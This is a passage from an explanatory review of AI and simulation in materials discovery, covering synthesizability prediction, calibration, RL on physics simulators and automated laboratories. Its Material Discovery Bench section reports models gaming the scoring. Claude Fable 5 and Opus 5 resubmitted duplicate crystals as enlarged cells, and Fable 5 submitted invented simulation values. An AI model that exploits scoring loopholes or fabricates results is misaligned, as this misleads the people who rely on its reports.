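| 0.5 or below | 12 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Three of the ten mixtures could in fact be ordered, but the network still separated the two groups well. A low probability of disorder did not mean that a compound would form, since eight of the twelve targets in the second row failed in other ways. The network works well alongside a hull because it learns from measured structures instead of calculated energies, so its mistakes should be largely different from the hull's.

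### Predicting whether chemists can make a compound

Other models try to predict synthesizability, meaning whether a compound can be made. The main difficulty is the training data. Databases record which compounds chemists have made, but an unmade compound may be impossible to make or untried. Developers therefore treat unmade compounds as unlabelled, a method called positive-unlabelled learning.

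Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad trained SyntheFormer to predict which crystals can be synthesized, using Materials Project entries up to August 2018 (*Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). They tested it on 12,784 entries from 2019 to 2025, of which chemists had made 130. At a threshold chosen on earlier data, it accepted 121 of the 130, and 10.3% of all the compounds it accepted had been made. Of the compounds accepted by three rival models retrained on the same data, 1.5 to 2.9% had been made.

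Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also report that a compound that has been made scores higher than one that has not in 73.5% of pairs. This is inconsistent with a threshold that accepts 93.1% of the made compounds and rejects 91.7% of the others, which implies that the made compound scores higher in at least 0.931 × 0.917, or 85%, of pairs. If 73.5% is correct, at most about 4% of the accepted compounds could be ones that have been made.

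In the paper's comparison, keeping every compound within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull recovers 84% of the compounds in the database that have been made, while SyntheFormer recovers 94% with a similar number of false positives. However, 94% of the made compounds were in SyntheFormer's training data, which favours it in this comparison.

In 2025, chemists reported making two high-scoring compounds that the database listed as unmade, Y₆Fe(SiS₇)₂ and BaYb₂F₈. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues identified these cases by checking high-scoring compounds against recent papers, so they do not show how many low-scoring compounds chemists made.

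A model trained on past syntheses learns both what is possible and what chemists have chosen to try. Prein and colleagues made seven compounds with the help of such a model, and six were already known, though missing from the model's lists of known materials. It is encouraging that the model identified them, but the work yielded little new chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues argue that the strongest tests use compositions that nobody has examined.

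### Calibrating simulations with measurements

Measurements can be used to correct a simulation as well as test it. OpenFF's developers, for example, fitted their force field to measured properties of liquids. For crystals, the simplest method is to fit a correction to the calculated energies. A functional that makes pure A 40 meV per atom too stable moves the hypothetical compound A₃B from 50 to 70 meV per atom above its hull. The same error makes each compound's formation energy too high by 40 meV times its fraction of A, or 20 meV per atom for AB. If chemists have measured the formation energies of AB and a few other compounds of A, researchers can identify this pattern and add 40 meV per atom to the energy of pure A. This moves A₃B back to 50 meV per atom above the hull, even though nobody has made it.

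The correction assumes that the new compound has the same kind of error as the measured ones. That assumption can fail when an element is in an unusual charge state, as nickel is in NiCl₃.

If a functional underestimates band gaps by 0.9 eV on average, with a scatter of 0.3 eV around that average, its typical error is √(0.9² + 0.3²), or 0.95 eV. Ten measurements are enough to estimate the average shift, and correcting for it cuts the typical error to about 0.31 eV. Reducing the error further requires learning how it varies with chemistry, which takes many more measurements. A neural network can learn this more complicated correction. Researchers train it on many simulated values and then adjust it with a smaller set of measured ones.

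Battery researchers have used a related method that reuses what a network learned from other data. They trained a classifier on 548 lithium compounds with measured conductivity and used it to pick 241 compounds likely to conduct lithium ions very well. An experiment confirmed one of them, Li₉B₁₉S₃₃, but one result is too few to give a success rate.

A check can also leave a candidate unclassified where there are few measurements or known phases. SyntheFormer does this for scores between 0.25 and 0.30, which covers 5.8% of its test set. But middling scores don't reliably identify candidates with too little evidence, because a model can give a confident score to a compound unlike anything in its training data. Jakob and colleagues' network classified only one of the ten GNoME crystals as ordered. That crystal contains actinium, and they put little trust in the result because the training data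 include so few compounds of such elements.

Counting the available reference data is a more direct test. Prakash and colleagues designed a reward that ignores crystals with few known competitors. An and colleagues instead give such crystals a lower score, which treats unexplored chemistry as if it were unpromising.

### When an experiment is worth more than another simulation

One filter leaves 260 of the 1,000 candidates, and 80 of those are good, so a laboratory makes 3.25 compounds for each good one it finds. The table shows how a second filter changes that number, which helps in deciding when to run one. It assumes that good candidates always form.

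| Mistakes of the second filter | Syntheses per good candidate | The filter saves money if one check costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6 | 42% of a synthesis |
| Half of the false passes shared | 2.7 | 14% of a synthesis |
| All shared | 3.25 | Never |

At 4 cents per core-hour, relaxing a small crystal with r2SCAN costs about $1 to $6. A synthesis that includes a week in a furnace costs far more, so a calculation can be worth running even if it adds little to earlier ones. More simulation stops helping when all the available calculations share the same remaining error.

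*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) analyses a general version of this choice and divides a simulator's error into two parts. One part comes from using the simulator under conditions different from those in which it was calibrated, and randomized experiments can reveal it. The other part comes from the form of the model, and more data cannot reduce it. In materials science, a model that represents only ordered crystals would have this second kind of error, however many syntheses researchers used to refit it.

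The revised version, *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, explains why routine data can fail to reveal a model's error. A shop that sells out learns that customers bought everything it stocked, but not whether they would have bought more. Refitting its sales model to those figures does not help, because the shop has never tried a larger order. Similarly, a laboratory that makes only its top-ranked crystals learns how many of them fail to form, but not how many of the rejected ones would have formed.

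Parikh and colleagues prove that trying other actions cannot help on average if the simulator is still correct. If it may be wrong about an untried action, the only way to find out is to try that action, which leads to a loss if the simulator is right. Suppose each such trial loses at least p. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and misses 20% of real changes then has an expected loss of at least (1 − 0.05 − 0.20)p, or 0.75p. An experiment is worth this loss when the data already collected do not show which action is best, or when the model lags behind an ongoing change.

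They tested these ideas on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When a wrong order cost little, no strategy beat the original simulator's by more than about 3%. When mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at most of the machines in ways that sales did not show, limited experiments earned a median of 72% more than the simulator's strategy, and refitting the simulator to routine sales earned 51% more. When nothing had changed, the experiments reduced earnings by about 2%.

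The simulator helped in deciding whether to run a test and in estimating what it would cost. It did not help in choosing between tests, since picking them at random from the same list worked about as well as picking those with the highest simulated gain.

Parikh and colleagues did not study chemistry, and the laws of chemistry do not drift as demand does. But a search for materials moves from familiar compounds to unfamiliar ones, which can affect a model calibrated on the familiar ones in a similar way. Parikh and colleagues also show that a test is worth more when what it reveals applies to more machines. Likewise, a synthesis should be worth more in a chemical family with hundreds of candidates than in one with a single candidate.

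The argument also supports making some candidates that the checks reject, as Gautier and colleagues did with nine compounds they had predicted to be unstable. Chemists who make the 25 crystals that An and colleagues recommend could also make a random sample of the 84 that passed every stability test but fell below the final score's cutoff. If both groups formed equally often, the score would not have improved on the stability tests in predicting which crystals form.

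## How far can AI systems learn chemistry and materials science from simulators alone?

Language models trained on simulated answers get better at physics exam questions and at picking the lowest-energy compound from a list. Nobody has shown that this training makes them better at predicting laboratory results. In 2026, a startup asked seven leading models to find new materials for computer chips. The models proposed more than 500 that looked promising in simulation, but only one came with a recipe that the startup's grader rated worth trying.

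### Three ways to train with a simulator

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Nan Jiang, 2025) argues that researchers often misunderstand each other about simulators because they have different uses in mind. A "digital twin" is a close copy of the real system, and what the model learns in it is applied directly in the real world. A "vibe simulator" is a rough copy that researchers use to debug a training method before running it on real data. They keep the method and discard what the model learned in the simulator.

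The crystal generators trained on a learned potential use it as a digital twin, because their proposals are meant for the laboratory. A company that plans to train a model on laboratory results could use a rough simulator as a rehearsal. Jiang stresses that a rehearsal must copy the limits of the real system. If the laboratory can make 50 samples a week and a third of the syntheses fail, the simulator should evaluate no more than 50 samples per round and withhold about a third of the results.

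A model can also use a simulator for practice, a third use that Jiang does not discuss. It then applies what it has learned to other problems, much as a student does exercises before an exam.

The effect of a simulator's error depends on how the simulator is used. Suppose a simulator makes every fluoride look 100 meV per atom too stable. If it serves as a digital twin, a generator trained on it will fill its list of candidates with fluorides that decompose. If it serves as a rehearsal, the error hardly matters, because the researchers only want to know whether their method can find the best simulated compound. A simulator without noise or failed syntheses would mislead them more. If it serves as a practice ground, the model may learn a false rule about fluorides but still learn correctly that the charges in a crystal must balance.

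When a simulator is used for practice, the designers also choose the questions, so they can leave out those on which it is inaccurate. In a search for new materials, the generator produces the candidates, and training steers it towards the simulator's errors.

### Practice on simulated mechanics

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model on classical mechanics questions generated from simulations. A program called Sim2Reason assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, and MuJoCo, a simulator popular in robotics, calculates how each scene moves. Sim2Reason turns the result into a question, such as how fast a certain block is moving after three seconds. The model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulated value. This stage of training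 uses no human-written physics problems.

The simulation sometimes reached an event that the description had not covered, such as a block hitting a pulley. The program detected these events from sudden jumps in acceleration and cut the recording there. Some questions also had shortcuts. For example, a model might treat a block and the movable wedge it slides on as a single object and still get the right number. To find these questions, the program removed a part of the scene or glued a joint, ran the simulation again and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This removed about 15% of the questions.

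Training helped the smallest model much more when the questions had been through the shortcut filter. On 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, this 3-billion-parameter model scored 5.7% before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones.

All five models improved on the Olympiad problems, by 4 to 8 percentage points. That is only three to six more problems per model, but the models also improved on other tests. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 52% on mechanics questions from an Indian university entrance exam and from 78% to 83% on a set of mathematics problems. It also solved a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star in four of eight attempts, compared with none before training, although the simulator had no scenes of that kind.

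The training method affected how well the skill carried over. Training the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 200,000 solutions written by stronger models raised its score on simulated questions slightly but lowered its Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%. RL raised the Olympiad score to 25.2%.

Prabhudesai and colleagues call this transfer from simulation to the real world, but their real-world test is a set of exam questions about idealized blocks and strings that obey the same equations as the simulator. The models therefore never had to cross a simulation-to-reality gap like the one in chemistry. The team says it trained the models to reason without a simulator because the models could not write working simulation code. That reason is weaker now that AI agents routinely run simulations, and an agent that can call a simulator may gain less from learning to do without one.

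### Practice on simulated crystals

*Mat-Pref* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) applied a similar idea to chemistry. It has 10,837 multiple-choice questions about which element to swap into a crystal, with answers from the Materials Project's DFT calculations. One asks which of barium, calcium, lead and cadmium should replace the strontium in SrTiO₃ to give the most negative formation energy. The answer is calcium, at −3.51 eV per atom, followed by barium at −3.47. Other questions ask for the largest band gap.

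Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate about 7,000 explanations written by a larger model, then was trained with RL on the same questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The whole process cost less than $50. The table compares Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers with that of a model about 30 times larger that did not get this training. Random guessing would score 22 to 25%.

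| Test questions | Small model after imitation | Small model after RL | Untrained large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crystals from familiar structure families | 44.9% | 65.2% | 43.8% |
| Three structure families left out of training | 47.9% | 71.6% | 45.4% |
| Band gaps of crystals seen only in formation-energy questions | 50.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The small model did better on unfamiliar families than on familiar ones because the band-gap questions about unfamiliar families were easier. The band-gap questions about familiar families mostly involved transition metals, whose d electrons make the answer hard to guess, while those about unfamiliar families included more metals such as aluminium and gallium, where simple rules about size work well. On the formation-energy questions, which give a fairer comparison, the model answered 71.2% correctly for familiar families and 69.9% for unfamiliar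 ones, so the skill carried over.

There is weaker evidence that practice on formation energies improves answers about band gaps, because the training set also contained 1,592 band-gap questions about other crystals. Those questions may explain some or all of the gain in the table's last row.

Leung and colleagues also suggest that the model had already learned most of the answers before RL, and that RL only made it choose them more consistently. They point out that after the imitation stage, it gave the correct answer at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. But a model guessing at random among four options would do equally well, since 1 − 0.75⁸ is 0.90.

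The simulated answers may also differ from measured ones. Calcium ranks ahead of barium in SrTiO₃ by 40 meV per atom, about a quarter of PBE's average error in formation energies. Some of the error cancels between such similar compounds, but a measurement could still reverse the order. Formation energy is also a poor guide to stability, because it ignores competing compounds. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures reasoning consistent with DFT and does not predict the outcome of real syntheses.

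### Material Discovery Bench

*Material Discovery Bench*, from the startup Discovered Materials, tests the whole task of finding a material and working out how to make it. The company looks for electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Chipmakers want to stack memory directly on top of processors, which would save energy, but the insulating layers between them trap heat.

The company gave seven language models simulation tools and let each work for 30 to 100 million tokens per run. A candidate had to meet several targets in simulation:

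- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin (glass manages about 1)
- a dielectric constant below 10, so that neighbouring wires disturb each other less
- a Young's modulus of at least 20 GPa and a shear modulus of at least 6 GPa
- stable vibrations.

The list does not include the energy above the hull, so a candidate could pass and still tend to decompose. Diamond meets all these targets but is hard to put on a chip, because good diamond films usually grow at 700 °C or more, which would damage the wiring. The models therefore also had to propose a recipe for depositing each material as a thin film.

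The table shows how many materials per run met the simulated targets, and the verdicts on recipes from the four models for which the company gives a breakdown.

| Model | Materials per run | Not worth attempting | Possible but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | – | 0 |
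| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | – | 0 |

A language model graded the recipes using criteria from thin-film researchers, who also checked its grading. It rejected about nine in ten of the recipes in the breakdown as critically flawed, and some would have been dangerous to try. The most common flaw was the lack of a reasonable route to the intended crystal.

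The grader is a learned model used in place of an experiment, so its rejection of a recipe is weaker evidence than a failed synthesis. It may have rejected some recipes that would work. The company could estimate how many by trying a random sample of the rejected ones.

The company is instead trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. As of 20 October 2026, it had reported no successful synthesis, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). According to the article, "new" meant there was no record of anyone depositing the material as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. Some of the 500 compositions may therefore be familiar to chemists in other forms.

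Some models also exploited the scoring. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. Doubling or tripling a crystal's repeating cell doesn't change the crystal, but the novelty check compared only the cells, so it counted each larger cell as a new material. Claude Opus 5 did this 10 times in one run. Like the repacked metals in the work of Prakash and colleagues, this was a loophole in the scoring code. A more accurate simulator would not close it. The check could have prevented these repeats by reducing every crystal to its smallest cell before comparing them.

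In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although the instructions asked for values from its own simulations. One of its tables listed a hydrogen-coated diamond film at 660 watts per metre-kelvin and marked the value as never measured. Its simulated values for the next thinner and next thicker films were 684 and 658, so it probably guessed the number from those two. The instructions also warned that the grader would recalculate the values, so inventing a number was not enough to pass.

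OpenAI's models exploited the scoring less, but their output became confused during long runs. All seven models are older than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may write better recipes.

The models did better on properties than on recipes, probably because their tools could check the properties. A model could simulate a film's conductivity and try another composition if it was too low. It had no similar way to test a recipe.

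### The case for putting a laboratory in the loop

Periodic Labs wants to train language models on the results of its own experiments, mainly to find a high-temperature superconductor. *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (Pandey, 2025) explains the plan from inside the company. A language model proposes a compound and is rewarded for a higher transition temperature, T_c. Simulations give rapid feedback on some proposals, while robots make other proposed compounds and measure their true T_c. Pandey expects this to let AI improve at physics as steadily as at mathematics or programming.

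The rapid feedback is the weak point. Simulations predict transition temperatures well for hydrides under pressure, but none reliably predicts them for cuprates, which are the best superconductors at ordinary pressure. The reward would therefore depend on the robots' experiments for the materials where the company most hopes to find something. A model trained mainly on the simulated reward would drift towards conventional superconductors, because they are the only ones the simulation can score.

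The company's founders, Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, consider experiments indispensable. Fedus helped to create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Cubuk worked on GNoME at Google DeepMind, so neither of them doubts the value of computing. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview, they give three reasons:

- Published measurements are noisy. One of their engineers found that reported values of a single property differed by many orders of magnitude, and a model that trains on such data can only reproduce the spread.
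- Researchers rarely publish failures, so a model sees almost no examples of what does not work.
- Science proceeds by trial and correction, which a model cannot learn without acting on the world.

Fedus says the company corrects its simulators when they disagree with experiment. Cubuk told Physics Today that theory and simulations "are not enough" for solid-state physics (*Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, 2026).

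Unpublished failures matter especially for synthesis recipes. Suppose 90 of 100 attempts at a type of synthesis fail and chemists publish only the 10 successes. A model trained on the papers would have no examples of the method failing. A simulator cannot correct this bias because it does not simulate the synthesis.

Cubuk also argues that a measured reward is hard to hack. That is true of a simple measurement such as electrical resistance, but many laboratory results need interpretation, and errors in interpretation make the reward less reliable. A-Lab's software, for example, misidentified known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. A model rewarded on the software's output would have learned to propose more such compounds.

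Periodic Labs is working on that step. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus:数学之后,AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview with Fedus, the company released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. The model interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. It has about a trillion parameters and was trained further on data from the company's laboratory. It outperformed GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test. Fedus says the company built it partly because its scientists soon had more data than they could understand.

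Lila Sciences, another company with automated laboratories, gives simulators a smaller role. *LILA's ADVANCED AI* describes the company's laboratories as the verifier that supplies the reward. The model can use molecular dynamics and quantum chemistry programs as tools when it designs an experiment. A simulator's errors therefore do not enter the reward directly. If a model relies too much on DFT for iron compounds, its experiments fail and its reward falls, so it can learn when to ignore the simulation.

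The scale of Lila's laboratory data is hard to judge. Beam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, reports in *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* that Lila's platform and laboratories have produced trillions of tokens, compared with about 15 trillion on the whole internet. But the count includes both data and the models' own reasoning, so it gives little idea of how many experiments Lila has run. Beam also lists fields in which the platform has found new solutions but gives no measurements.

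*The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that experiments are the bottleneck but doubts that these companies act on it, because their job advertisements favour experimentalists less than one would expect if data were the main problem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Materials science has no comparable collection of recipes and failures.

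### The case for better simulators

The strongest argument for relying on simulators is that physicists have known the basic quantum mechanical equations that govern chemistry for a century, so DFT's errors come from approximations that more computing and better methods can improve. Where the approximations already suit the problem, simulation can rival measurement. Theorists predicted that LaSc₂H₂₄ would superconduct at room temperature under high pressure, and experimenters later measured a T_c of up to 298 K. In drug design, the errors of the best binding calculations are not much larger than the disagreement between two laboratory methods.

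AI should also improve the simulators. Agents can already write and test new functionals, and researchers can train learned potentials without running experiments. If calculations became as accurate as measurements for most properties, a company would need to make only its last few candidates in the lab.

Simulating a material's properties would not show how to make it. Kleiner Perkins' *CuspAI a search engine for materials that don't exist yet* describes a company that tries to predict both. Users describe the properties they need, and CuspAI's agents search a database, generate new candidates, and simulate how each would perform and whether anyone could make it. Kleiner Perkins has invested in the company, and its description gives no figures for how often the synthesis predictions are right.

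Many syntheses take days, far longer than a direct simulation can cover, and better accuracy does not solve this problem. Faster methods skip the atomic detail, but they work only if the processes that matter are known in advance.

The other obstacle is missing information. Fedus notes that two groups can follow the same recipe and get different results, and that a phrase such as "we synthesized this material" leaves out a huge number of choices. Grain size, moisture and impurities can all affect the product. Even a perfect simulator would need these details as input, and nobody has recorded them for most published syntheses.

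Even researchers with a strong background in simulation tend to see it as a filter. Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a co-founder of Lila Sciences, says in MIT's *Accelerating science with AI and simulations* that his group's computational tools help experimentalists sort ideas from AI. Cubuk was more cautious about AI for materials in 2024 than he is now. Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* links the new optimism to better reasoning models and laboratory robots rather than better simulators.

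### Which steps can speed up

AI has progressed very fast in mathematics, partly because a computer can check a proof. 机器之心 notes that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with proofs that a program can verify. Only some of the steps in finding a material can be checked as quickly.

| Step | What limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Proposing candidates and calculating their energies | Computing power |
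| Finding missing competing phases | Computing power |
| Improving functionals and learned potentials | Computing power and accurate reference data, which are scarce for strongly correlated electrons |
| Interpreting X-ray patterns | Computing power, if the pattern can distinguish the possible structures |
| Choosing a recipe | Records of past syntheses, including failures |
| Making samples | The number of robots and furnaces |
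| Long heating, crystal growth and ageing | The duration of the process |

The last two rows differ in that buying more furnaces would let a company make more samples at once but would not shorten a week of heating. The RL training run by Prakash and colleagues checked 48,000 crystals in 750 rounds and took eight hours. At A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, making 48,000 samples would take about 39 years, or one year with 39 such laboratories. But if every round included a week in the furnace, 750 rounds would take more than 14 years, however many laboratories took part.

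Training on laboratory results therefore has to use far fewer rounds, with many samples in each. Ten rounds of 4,800 samples would take about ten weeks of heating, but the model could adjust its approach only nine times. A simulator can provide hundreds of quick rounds between laboratory batches, as long as each batch is also used to correct the simulator.

The same arithmetic limits how much faster computing alone can make a project. If one cycle of design, synthesis and measurement takes 30 days, seven of them in the furnace, the cycle can become at most about four times faster, even if everything else takes no time. Martynenko (2026), in *HPCWire covers Mat3ra AlphaFilm*, describes a project that aims to develop thin films up to 30 times faster. At that speed, a 30-day cycle would take one day, including all the laboratory work.

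AlphaFilm, led by the simulation company Mat3ra, has US government funding and studies thin films for chips and sensors. These films are full of defects that simulations of perfect crystals miss. The team plans to speed up the laboratory work as well as the calculations. A national laboratory will deposit films whose thickness and composition vary across a single wafer, so one deposition gives many samples. An automated microscope at the University of Tennessee will measure them, and a fast model built on the physics simulations will predict the effects of temperature, roughness and oxygen. The project aims for a 30-fold speed-up, but it won its first funding only in July 2026.

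Ageing tests are the hardest to shorten. Engineers often heat a material to make it degrade faster and then extrapolate to normal temperatures, but the extrapolation fails if the material degrades by a different process when hot. A solar-cell material that has to last 20 years may therefore need years of outdoor testing, even if an AI system found it in an afternoon.
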